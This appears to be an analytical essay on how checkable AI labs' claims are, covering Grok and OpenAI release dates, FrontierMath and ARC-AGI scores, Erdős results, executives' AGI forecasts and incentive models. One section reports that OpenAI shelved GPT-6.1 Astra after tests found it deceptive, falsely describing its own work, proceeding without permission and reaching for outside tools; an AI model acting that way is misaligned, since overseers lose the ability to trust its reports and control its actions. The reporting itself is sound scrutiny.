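Grok 5 had not come out by the end of the first quarter of 2026. Overchat, a chatbot company that follows the model, then thought it would most likely come out in the second quarter. In late May Musk announced that training had finished on a smaller Grok model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) reported his estimate that it would be released in two to three weeks, or mid-June at the latest.

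Grok 4.5 came out on July 8. It was apparently the model Musk had described in May, about three weeks late. Musk called it "Opus-class", after Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026). Later that month he promoted the next model, with 2 trillion parameters, as better "in every way" (Basenor, *xAI's 2T Model*, 2026). By August, according to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, the target for Grok 5 was the end of 2026, with Grok 4.6 and 4.7 due first. Musk expected Grok 5 to have about 6 trillion parameters. Its target date had slipped by about nine months since the start of the year.

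To his credit, Musk gave dates clear enough to be proved wrong. His claim about performance is harder to test, because "every frontier model out there" could mean the models that existed when he spoke in 2025 or the ones that exist when Grok 5 comes out. The delay has made this ambiguity matter more, since rivals have improved so much that Grok 5 could easily beat the first group and lose to the second. The 10% chance he gave is also hard to refute, since he himself thought Grok 5 would probably fall short.

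A lab can miss a release date even when it correctly predicts how training will go. In 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 for weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

### The model OpenAI kept back

OpenAI abandoned another date because of what it found in its own tests. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

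Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some respects, such as "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it told users about the work it had done. Her fullest account is in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the *Journal* reported more specifically that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or hadn't done. The model also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

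Outsiders cannot check any of this, including the reduction in laziness, because they never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain called the company's bar for releases "extremely high" but did not say how much deception would have been acceptable. MacRumors (2026) reported that by late November OpenAI was bringing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ChatGPT's paying users. Customers can test that model, but their tests will not show how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

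Still, Jain's account is easier to believe than most launch claims, because OpenAI gave up a release shortly before its annual developer conference and admitted that a new model was in some ways worse than the old one. A company might do this to look responsible, but it could achieve that without giving up as much.

### Testing a score

Models have improved enormously since the best-known check of a lab's benchmark score, but it is still a good example of how such a check works. In December 2024 OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, said that every model then available scored under 2% on FrontierMath, the benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and that OpenAI was seeing over 25% internally with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a question,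 so Chen was describing a model that could spend an unusually long time on each problem or make many attempts in parallel.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, published its test results for the model on April 18. The model scored about 10% on FrontierMath.

Chance can't explain a gap that large. On a set of 300 problems, a model that solves 10% on average would usually score between about 6.5% and 13.5%. More likely, Epoch and OpenAI tested different things. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* concluded that OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the one on sale. Gülen's (2025) *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* reports that OpenAI described the public version as "tuned for speed".

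Chen may have told the truth. He said the result was internal and named the setting. But most people who remembered the claim probably remembered "o3" and "25%", and the o3 they could buy solved less than half as many of these problems. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by also giving a score at the computing power it planned to offer customers, or by saying it hadn't decided that yet.

Epoch also had ties to OpenAI, which had commissioned and paid for the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough about this, even with some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI also had many of the problems and their solutions before it announced o3. According to The Decoder, it had agreed only verbally not to train on them. A model trained on the answers can get a high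 score from memory. Epoch's main protection was a separate set of problems that it kept from OpenAI, because a model that had memorized answers would do much worse on those.

Epoch's funding gave it a reason to go easy on OpenAI, but it published an unflattering result anyway, which is some evidence of its independence. Readers would not have known how much they needed that evidence if the funding had not been disclosed.

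### Two announcements about Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a claim about GPT-5 that was discredited almost immediately. It concerned the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traced how the claim grew. It began with a modest post joking that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by finding out that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. Another mathematician, Mark Sellke, then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

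Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom explained that when he lists a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Weil deleted the post, but other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim.

Sellke correctly described the problems as "listed as open", while Weil wrongly called them "previously unsolved", a difference that a hurried reader might miss. Bloom could settle the matter without access to GPT-5 because the evidence was in published papers. It's a pity Weil overstated the result, since finding an obscure proof that the list's keeper missed is useful in itself.

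Seven months later OpenAI made a much bigger claim about Erdős and got it right. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved his unit distance conjecture, from 1946. The question is how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place *n* points on a flat surface. An evenly spaced row gives *n* − 1 pairs and an ordinary square grid gives about 2*n*. For almost 80 years the best arrangement anyone knew was a grid rescaled in a clever way, which gives

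*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* grows too (very slowly), so the exponent sinks toward 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must do this for any arrangement. The model found a family of arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that the amount can be 0.014. That sounds tiny, but any fixed amount is enough to refute the conjecture.

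This time OpenAI brought in mathematicians before announcing the proof. They checked it and wrote a companion paper, and OpenAI published both. Bloom, one of the contributors, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

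Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the model was not available to the public. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it makes OpenAI's claims about the model harder to check. The company described it as a general-purpose system that nobody had trained specially for mathematics or aimed at this problem. It published only a shortened version of the model's reasoning, so readers have to take its word for the rest.

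OpenAI's announcement also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't include the number it failed to solve. OpenAI did measure how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing power, but that is only one problem, and OpenAI chose to study it further after learning that the model could solve it. A mathematician deciding whether to use the model would want to know its success rate on problems that weren't chosen because the model had already solved them.

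### What a good score can hide

Labs choose which benchmarks to put at the top of a model's launch page. OpenAI led with three on which Astra had a perfect or nearly perfect score, including 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles on which GPT-5 had done poorly. Scores this high can't show how much better the next model is. They also can't always be compared with rivals' scores, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, had no published result on ARC-AGI-3 when Astra came out.

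The 99.9% score also depended on the "harness", the software that passes tasks to the model and returns its answers. Willison pointed out that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's default one. The first run cost $19,000 and the second $26,000. OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so Astra could build on its earlier work.

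The higher score, 99.9%, may be the better guide for people who use Astra for long jobs, because they would want it to remember what it had already worked out. But someone comparing Astra with another company's model needs scores from the same harness. A rival tested on the default harness might score 30 points lower than Astra even if it is no less capable.

Labs also make ordinary mistakes. On September 22, 2026, almost three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores in its system card on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, because someone had configured the earlier tests wrongly. OpenAI recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice, but anyone who had already copied the old figures would have had to check again to find it.

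The hardest problem to rule out is that a model has already seen the test. FrontierMath's private problems help with that, but Our World in Data noted in 2026 that OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Keeping a test private also doesn't help if its answers are already public. In Epoch's test of AI research, for example, Astra partly rebuilt a published method from memory. Outsiders can't be sure whether a model has seen a test, because only the lab can search its training data for copies of the questions.

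### Which release claims are checkable

A claim about a release is checkable if someone outside the lab could show it to be false, using a model they can get or a result the lab has published. Musk's dates and Weil's post, which Bloom refuted, are both checkable. So is the unit distance proof, although OpenAI did not release the model. A benchmark score is checkable once the model is out, provided the lab describes the settings and other people can use them. Chen's 25% was only partly checkable, because Epoch could test the o3 that customers received but not the one Chen had described.

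"Ph.D.-level" and "Opus-class" are not checkable claims, because it is hard to imagine a result that would force Altman or Musk to withdraw them. Neither is "generational leap", Greg Brockman's description of Astra, according to Axios. Jain's account of GPT-6.1 Astra can't be checked either, though it is quite specific and probably true. Readers can reasonably believe a claim that nobody can check if the speaker had little to gain from making it up.

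Labs can meet this standard with trivial claims, such as a price or a score on a test that no customer cares about. But customers can also check whether a model is useful to them by giving it a week of their own work. Few would need to settle what "Ph.D.-level" means before deciding whether to keep paying.

Labs could help people who can't run such a trial or are choosing among several models. OpenAI could have put the 62.7% and 99.9% figures side by side at the top of its launch page, with the cost of each and a sentence explaining what its own harness does.

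## What labs say about transformative AI

People who want to know when transformative AI might come mostly rely on what a few executives say, because they can't try it as they can a new model. Altman and Amodei write essays on their own websites, Musk posts on X, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, tends to give interviews.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Google reorganized the lab in August 2026 after model delays and several prominent departures, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Hassabis became the lab's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab.

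Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected three well-known forecasts: Amodei's at Davos in January 2025, Altman's to Bloomberg the same month, and Musk's from late 2024. The table lists these with other statements made since 2023. If a speaker gave a number of years, the deadline is counted from the date of the statement.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Claim | Deadline | Probability |
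|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and two colleagues, on OpenAI's website | It is "conceivable" that AI will exceed expert skill in most domains | 2033 | None |
| Sept 2024 | Altman, on his blog | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days (!)" | About 2030 to 2035 | None |
| Jan 2025 | Altman, to Bloomberg | AGI will "probably get developed" | January 2029 | "Probably" |
| June 2025 | Altman, on his blog | "Systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | "Likely" |
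| Feb 2026 | Altman, at a summit in India | "Early versions of true superintelligence" may be near | About 2028 | None |
| Sept 2026 | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, to reporters | "Welcome to the AGI era" | Already here | None |
| Aug 2023 | Amodei, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | In an hour's conversation, AI could pass for a well-educated person | 2025 or 2026 | None |
| Oct 2024 | Amodei, in an essay | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | None |
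| Jan 2025 | Amodei, at Davos | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | None ("will") |
| May 2025 | Amodei, to Axios | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 | None |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei, in an essay | Powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" | None | "Strong chance" of very soon |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei, on Patel's podcast | A "country of geniuses" in a data center | One to three years; ten years | About 50%; about 90% |
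| June 2026 | Amodei, in an essay | Powerful AI, if scaling laws hold a little longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely", on that condition |
| May 2023 | Hassabis, at a *Wall Street Journal* event | AGI in a few years, "maybe within a decade" | 2033 | None |
| Oct 2023 | Shane Legg of DeepMind, on Patel's podcast | AGI | 2028 | 50% |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind, in a safety paper | "Plausible" that AI will match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks | 2030 | None |
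| July 2025 | Hassabis, on Lex Fridman's podcast | AGI | 2030 | 50% |
| Jan 2026 | Hassabis, at Davos | AGI | End of the decade | 50% |
| Nov 2026 | Kavukcuoglu, to the *Financial Times* | AGI is the long-term goal | None | None |
| July 2023 | Musk, at xAI's launch event | Superintelligence | 2028 or 2029 | None |
| March 2024 | Musk, on X | AI smarter than any one person; smarter than everyone combined | 2025; 2029 | "Probably", for both |
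| Dec 2024 | Musk, on X | The same two events | End of 2025; 2030 | "Increasingly likely"; about 100% |
| Jan 2026 | Musk, at Davos | The same two events | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest; 2030 or 2031 | "Might"; "probably" |

### What anyone could observe

Most of these claims compare AI with people, and no single event would settle the comparison. AI has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but when Epoch AI tried models on its own everyday work, none met its standard for an employee. People who disagree about whether AI is "better than almost all humans at almost all things" can therefore each cite a result that supports their view.

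Altman's forecast for 2026 did better in this respect. "Novel insights" is a vague term, but the disproof of Erdős's conjecture would qualify under almost any definition.

Amodei's warning about jobs is the most concrete claim in the table, because governments publish unemployment figures every month, but it would still be hard to score. A recession could push unemployment to 10% without much help from AI. If unemployment stayed at 5%, Amodei could fairly point out that he had said "could" and that he wanted governments to act. If his warning led them to prevent the job losses, the forecast would look wrong.

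Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the transformation itself in more detail than anything the other three have written. He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, and thought that deaths from cancer might fall by 95% or more. Statisticians could easily track cancer deaths, but the 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives, so people who disagree about whether it has arrived will also disagree about the deadline. Measuring the speed-up also requires guessing what biologists would have achieved without AI, and his figures allow for anything between a fivefold and a twentyfold speed-up.

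He gave reasons for not promising a century's progress in a year. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, and some problems lack the data that any intelligence would need. Acknowledging these limits makes the essay more believable than the usual talk of superintelligence. The limits also mean that powerful AI could arrive on schedule and change little for several years.

Google DeepMind has drawn a similar distinction between having AGI and seeing its effects. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that skilled individual AI systems are not enough to transform an economy, and that the change comes when agents coordinate well enough to pass certain thresholds. Benchmarks that test one agent at a time would not measure this coordination. If they are right, a lab could forecast AGI to the month and still be wrong by years about its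 economic effects, so it matters which of the two an executive is talking about. Nearly every row of the table is about what AI can do.

Hassabis has come closest to proposing a test for AGI. He suggested to Fridman that researchers could train a system on everything written up to 1900 and see whether it came up with relativity, as Einstein did. The idea is clever because physicists would recognize the answer at once. But the test would be awkward to run, since there is much less text from before 1900 and researchers would have to keep out every hint of later physics. A failure might only mean that the system had too little training data. Other claims are even harder to test. Gizmodo quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that superintelligence was "in sight", which does not commit Meta to anything.

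### Which dates moved

Hassabis and Legg have hardly changed their dates. In May 2023 Hassabis said AGI might take up to ten years. Two years later he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and at Davos in January 2026 he said his timeline was much the same. Legg has said for well over a decade that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2028. The time remaining in both forecasts has shrunk as the years have passed, as it should if a forecaster learns nothing that changes the date.

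AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so a forecaster whose date for transformative AI hasn't changed should be able to explain why. Hassabis gave a partial explanation at Davos. He said AI improves fastest in subjects such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, while in the natural sciences somebody has to run an experiment.

Amodei's earliest possible date for transformative AI moved later by perhaps a year between his essays of October 2024 and January 2026. A date introduced by "as early as" is bound to move later unless the technology arrives by then, so this change alone is little evidence about his judgment.

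His podcast appearance in February 2026 is more useful because he gave numbers. He was about 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years, and had a hunch, which he put at roughly 50%, that it would take one to three. If he thought the chance was only about 50% by early 2029, he must have thought it was lower by early 2027, when the window on Anthropic's website ends. "Will emerge" therefore poorly described what the company's chief executive believed, at least by then.

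Amodei hedged heavily in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published a month before the podcast. He wrote that nothing he said about AI's dangers was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. A few paragraphs later he saw "a strong chance it could be very soon", which is hard to convert into a probability because "could" weakens "strong chance". The podcast gave a clearer forecast than the essay, although Amodei presumably took more care over the essay.

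Altman's forecasts are difficult to compare because he keeps changing what he is forecasting. He first predicted that AI would have experts' skill in most fields by 2033. In September 2024 he predicted superintelligence in a few thousand days, which put it in the 2030s. He then predicted AGI by January 2029, and by February 2026 he thought early superintelligence might arrive around 2028. Taken together, the forecasts show that he expects these milestones sooner than he used to. But "early versions of true superintelligence" might be a lower bar than "superintelligence", and if so, part of the apparent speed-up comes from the wording.

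### Musk's rolling year

Musk sets deadlines as close as those for a model release, but the event he predicts is as vague as any in the table. His forecasts therefore don't fit the usual contrast between near claims that people can check and distant ones that they can't.

In July 2023, Elon Musk expected superintelligence in five or six years. In March 2024, he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". In December 2024, he still expected this by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said it might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. Since March 2024, his predicted date has moved one to two years later, staying about a year away each time.

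"Smarter than any single human" has no agreed meaning. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and current models store more facts than anyone alive knows. If Musk announces on December 31, 2026 that AI has passed the mark, there will be no measurement to prove or refute his claim.

In January 2026 he said that AI "might" become smarter than any human by the end of the year, which implies that it hadn't happened yet. So his forecast for the end of 2025 was wrong by his own standard, however he defines intelligence. The same method works on any vague forecast that the forecaster renews after the deadline, but it can only show that a forecast was wrong, and it fails if the forecaster stops talking about the subject.

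His probabilities are also inconsistent. In late 2024 he said there was about a 100% chance that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. In January 2026 he said this would probably happen by "2030 or 2031". Someone certain of 2030 should not later add a year unless he has learned something he had thought impossible. Between those two forecasts, he gave his own Grok 5 a 10% chance of human-level intelligence while saying it would beat every other frontier model. If the best model in the world had a 10% chance of matching people, AI smarter than any person was far from likely at that point.

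Musk's one-year claims are therefore nearly useless as dates. They may still indicate direction, since his longer forecast, for AI that exceeds everyone combined, has moved only from 2029 to 2030 or 2031 in nearly two years. That forecast has been about as steady as Hassabis's, although the event Musk describes is even harder to define.

### What AGI has come to mean

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, "at human level, in many fields". The later description requires matching humans rather than outperforming them, and in many fields rather than in most work. GPT-6 Astra arguably meets it already, but Epoch's office trial suggests the model is much further from meeting the charter's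 definition.

Altman acknowledged in the essay that AGI was a weakly defined term. That August he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term" because different people and companies define it differently. They do, and this is a reasonable argument for talking about something more specific, as OpenAI did when it set its research goals for 2026 and 2028. It is a weaker argument for loosening the definition, because OpenAI already had its own in the charter and could have kept using it.

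*The Information* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Altman added a footnote to *Three Observations* saying that he did not mean to alter or interpret the definitions in that agreement. Under new terms in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Almost no other statement about AGI is subject to independent verification. Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" was a remark to reporters, not a declaration under those terms.

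AGI came to be seen as less important as the bar for it came down. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". People now expect the large consequences they once associated with AGI to come from superintelligence, which is still to come. Someone who remembers what OpenAI said about AGI in 2023 could easily read far more into a claim that AGI has arrived than the speaker intends.

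Amodei has avoided the term AGI, calling it imprecise and loaded with science fiction and hype. In January 2026 he repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word, so his forecasts from the two years are about the same thing. The definition includes a measurable requirement that the computers used to train the model can run millions of copies of it. He expected data centers to be large enough for this by about 2027. Speaking at Davos, he used the phrase better than "almost all humans at almost all things", which is a lower standard than his written definition's requirement that the AI beat Nobel Prize winners.

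Google DeepMind uses several definitions of AGI. In November 2023 a group of its researchers proposed a scale on which "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. The April 2025 safety paper described a higher level on that scale, the 99th percentile, as plausible by 2030. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, headlined this "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030", which omits "plausible" and the percentile. Legg's 2028 date is for what he calls "minimal AGI", a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Hassabis's definition requires all human cognitive abilities, including the kind of creativity that produced relativity. The two-year gap between their dates may not reflect any disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

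In June 2026 the lab added two levels above AGI, artificial superintelligence (ASI) and then Universal AI, in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Legg, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and others. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese article about the paper, reports that the bar for ASI is roughly what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years. The paper also considers a world in which no AI becomes cleverer than a person but the number of copies grows tenfold each year. After five years, 1,000 copies would become 100 million, which together would count as superintelligence. By this definition a lab could reach superintelligence by buying enough chips to run the copies, which is not what most people picture when Musk or Altman uses the word.

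Five months later, the lab had still not settled on a precise meaning of AGI, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which covered Kavukcuoglu's interview with the *Financial Times*.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In that interview, published on November 29, Kavukcuoglu also described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches. But the safety report that the lab published in October with its new model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

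The figures in the report fit either account. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. A lab can automate a lot of its coding without speeding up its research very much, as with the researchers whose coding got much faster while their other work did not.

Some of the difference comes from how people use the term "recursive self-improvement". Pachocki used it for AI systems that increasingly drive the development of their successors. Kavukcuoglu applied it to AI that helps people design, train and debug the next model. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, noted that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the loop runs on its own. The Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* was less careful in its Arabic version of the interview, موريس (2026), *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا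 للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, whose headline means "DeepMind: our AI models develop themselves".

AI can also be a major factor in progress without making progress faster. Suppose a lab's models improve by ten points a year on some index, and each point is harder to gain than the last. Without AI's help, the lab would have gained only seven points this year, but with it, the lab gains ten again. The safety team can then correctly report that progress hasn't accelerated, while the chief executive correctly credits AI with three of the ten points.

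Google released four Gemini 4 models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, between October 13 and November 18. They offer different trade-offs between speed and depth. Turning one generation of research into four products takes a lot of tuning and debugging, which AI does well, so Google could have sped up this work considerably without its best model improving any faster than before.

Timing may also matter a little. The News International reported that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from around 44% in April to 91% in September. If the benefits take a few months to reach a finished model, a report in October would have reflected few of them.

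The lab's explanations for Argon are harder to reconcile. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the report attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. Kavukcuoglu then told a newspaper that AI's own contribution was a major factor in a run of models that began with Argon. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "a major factor" leaves room for others. But someone who read only the report would think AI had made little difference to the lab's pace, which is the opposite of the impression the interview gives. The report was a safety document, in which acceleration counts as a danger, while the interview was with a new chief who also called leading the field the company's "top priority".

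Anthropic's experience makes the October finding look more surprising. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered this consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and wrote that full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. Google DeepMind may get less out of its AI tools than Anthropic does. The two findings also rest on different measures, and METR warned that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

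Google could narrow the gap between its two accounts by publishing its index for the months since October, along with the computing power behind each model. The computing figures are essential because Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and a lab with that many new chips might speed up even if its AI contributed nothing.

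## How incentives shape the two kinds of claim

Google DeepMind's safety report and its new chief's interview gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up the lab's research, and each suited its audience. Many people suspect that labs do something similar on a larger scale. On this view, labs stay fairly close to the facts about models that customers can try, and exaggerate about AI that nobody can. The argument goes roughly like this:

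1. Labs gain when people believe their claims.
2. An exaggeration costs a lab more if people are likely to catch it.
3. People catch exaggerated release claims sooner than exaggerated long-range claims.
4. So labs will exaggerate more in their long-range claims.

Some invented numbers show why this is plausible. Suppose a lab gains 50 from an exaggeration and loses 100 if it is exposed. An exaggerated release claim has a 90% chance of exposure within six months. If the lab discounts future losses by 15% a year, its expected loss is about 84, which is more than it gains. If the chance is still 90% but exposure would come only after five years, the expected loss falls to about 45, which is less than the gain. If the claim is also vague enough to reduce the chance of exposure to 30%, the expected loss falls to about 15.

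In this example, the claim's vagueness protects the lab even more than its distant date does, and a lab can be vague about next week's launch too. The claim of "Ph.D.-level intelligence" has lasted well because it is vague. Executives may also give less weight to the future than their companies do, because they may have changed jobs by the time anyone checks. Hassabis no longer runs the lab he was running when he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

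The example assumes that labs gain by sounding more optimistic than they are. They usually do, but not with every audience.

### What a lab gains when people believe it

Investors give labs the clearest incentive to talk about future AI. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that expectations matter most for technologies that have not reached the market, because their value is unproven and they still need funding. A lab can sell a chatbot on what it does today, but a data center that needs several times today's revenue to pay for itself is much harder to justify without talking about the AI that will run in it.

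Fundraising puts pressure on both kinds of claim. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, compared the industry unfavorably with Apple, which had just shown off a folding phone. Apple's executives could easily explain what the phone did, and viewers could decide whether they wanted one, whereas Altman, he wrote, was "desperate to demonstrate the potential of his models before he's out of cash". Shultz was discussing a mathematical result, and he suspected that OpenAI had taken credit for it from other researchers. If he was right, the need for money was distorting a claim about something that had already happened and that outsiders could investigate at once.

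Ambitious researchers may prefer to join a lab that says it is about to transform science, which gives labs a reason to say so. But once researchers join, they see the internal results, and they can resign and talk about them. This makes it risky for executives to tell the public something their staff know to be false, even about the distant future. That risk does little to restrain executives if the staff are as optimistic as they are.

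A lab's incentive when speaking to officials depends on what it wants from them. A lab seeking government support or quick action on cybersecurity has a reason to stress how fast AI is improving, while one hoping to avoid new rules has a reason to sound calmer. A finding of "no significant acceleration" is reassuring to a regulator.

Rivals also hear what labs say, so a lab with a real breakthrough may want to understate what it can do to hide the breakthrough from them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's assessment. Secrecy also makes exaggeration harder to detect, since a lab with excellent unpublished results and a lab with mediocre ones can both say they can't share the details.

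### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker and that listeners cannot verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. After hearing the speaker's message, the listener makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the speaker will, in effect, reveal only which range the truth lies in.

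For example, suppose a lab knows how many years away transformative AI is. Investors know only that it is between 0 and 20 years away, with every date equally likely. They want the most accurate estimate they can get, but the lab wants them to believe the date is two years sooner than it is.

Labs can't credibly give investors exact dates for transformative AI. If investors took the dates at face value, a lab that knew transformative AI was 12 years away would say 10. Investors would learn to add two years, so the lab would say 8, and eventually the numbers would be meaningless.

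But the lab can credibly say either "soon", meaning within 14 years, or "not soon", meaning 14 to 20. Investors who hear "soon" will estimate 7 years, the middle of the range, and those who hear "not soon" will estimate 17. A lab that knows the answer is 14 years would like investors to believe 12, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. The lab does better by saying "soon" if the true answer is less than 14 years and "not soon" if it is more, so it has no reason to lie.

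The lab could say more if its conflict of interest were smaller. If it wanted to shift investors' estimate by only one year, it could credibly distinguish three ranges instead of two. Investors could learn nothing from its statements if it wanted to shift their estimate by five years or more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a speaker and listener can communicate perfectly when their interests are identical and gain nothing by talking when their interests are exactly opposed.

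In the example, the lab doesn't mislead investors on average, because those who hear "soon" estimate 7 years and the true dates average 7 years. But their estimate is imprecise, since "soon" covers anything from tomorrow to 14 years away. Altman's "a few thousand days" is vague in much the same way. The cheap talk model therefore predicts something somewhat different from the argument about exaggeration. If listeners understand what a lab wants, its long-range claims should be vague but not especially misleading. The claims become misleading when listeners don't know how much to discount them, which is likely when the same lab has reasons to make progress sound fast to investors and slow to regulators.

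Release claims are closer to what economists call verifiable disclosure. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as the opposite extreme from cheap talk, because speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. OpenAI would be foolish to publish a false score for a model that anyone can test a week later, but it can lead its launch page with the three benchmarks on which the model did best. A reader should therefore check release claims for omissions and long-range claims for vagueness.

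### Forecasting for a reputation

Labs also want people to think they understand AI. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows mathematically that wanting to seem knowledgeable often doesn't keep forecasts honest.

In their model, everyone shares a starting estimate and each forecaster also has some private evidence. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two, and gives the private evidence a weight *w* that depends on how reliable it is. Suppose that people generally expect AGI in 10 years, that one forecaster's private evidence points to 4 years, and that the two are equally reliable. Then *w* is one half, and the honest forecast is 7 years. The forecaster's motives can change this:

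| What the forecaster wants | Weight on private evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 0.5 | 7 years |
| To seem well informed, to listeners who assume forecasts are honest | 0.25 | 8.5 years |
| To win a large contest for the closest forecast | 0.62 | 6.3 years |

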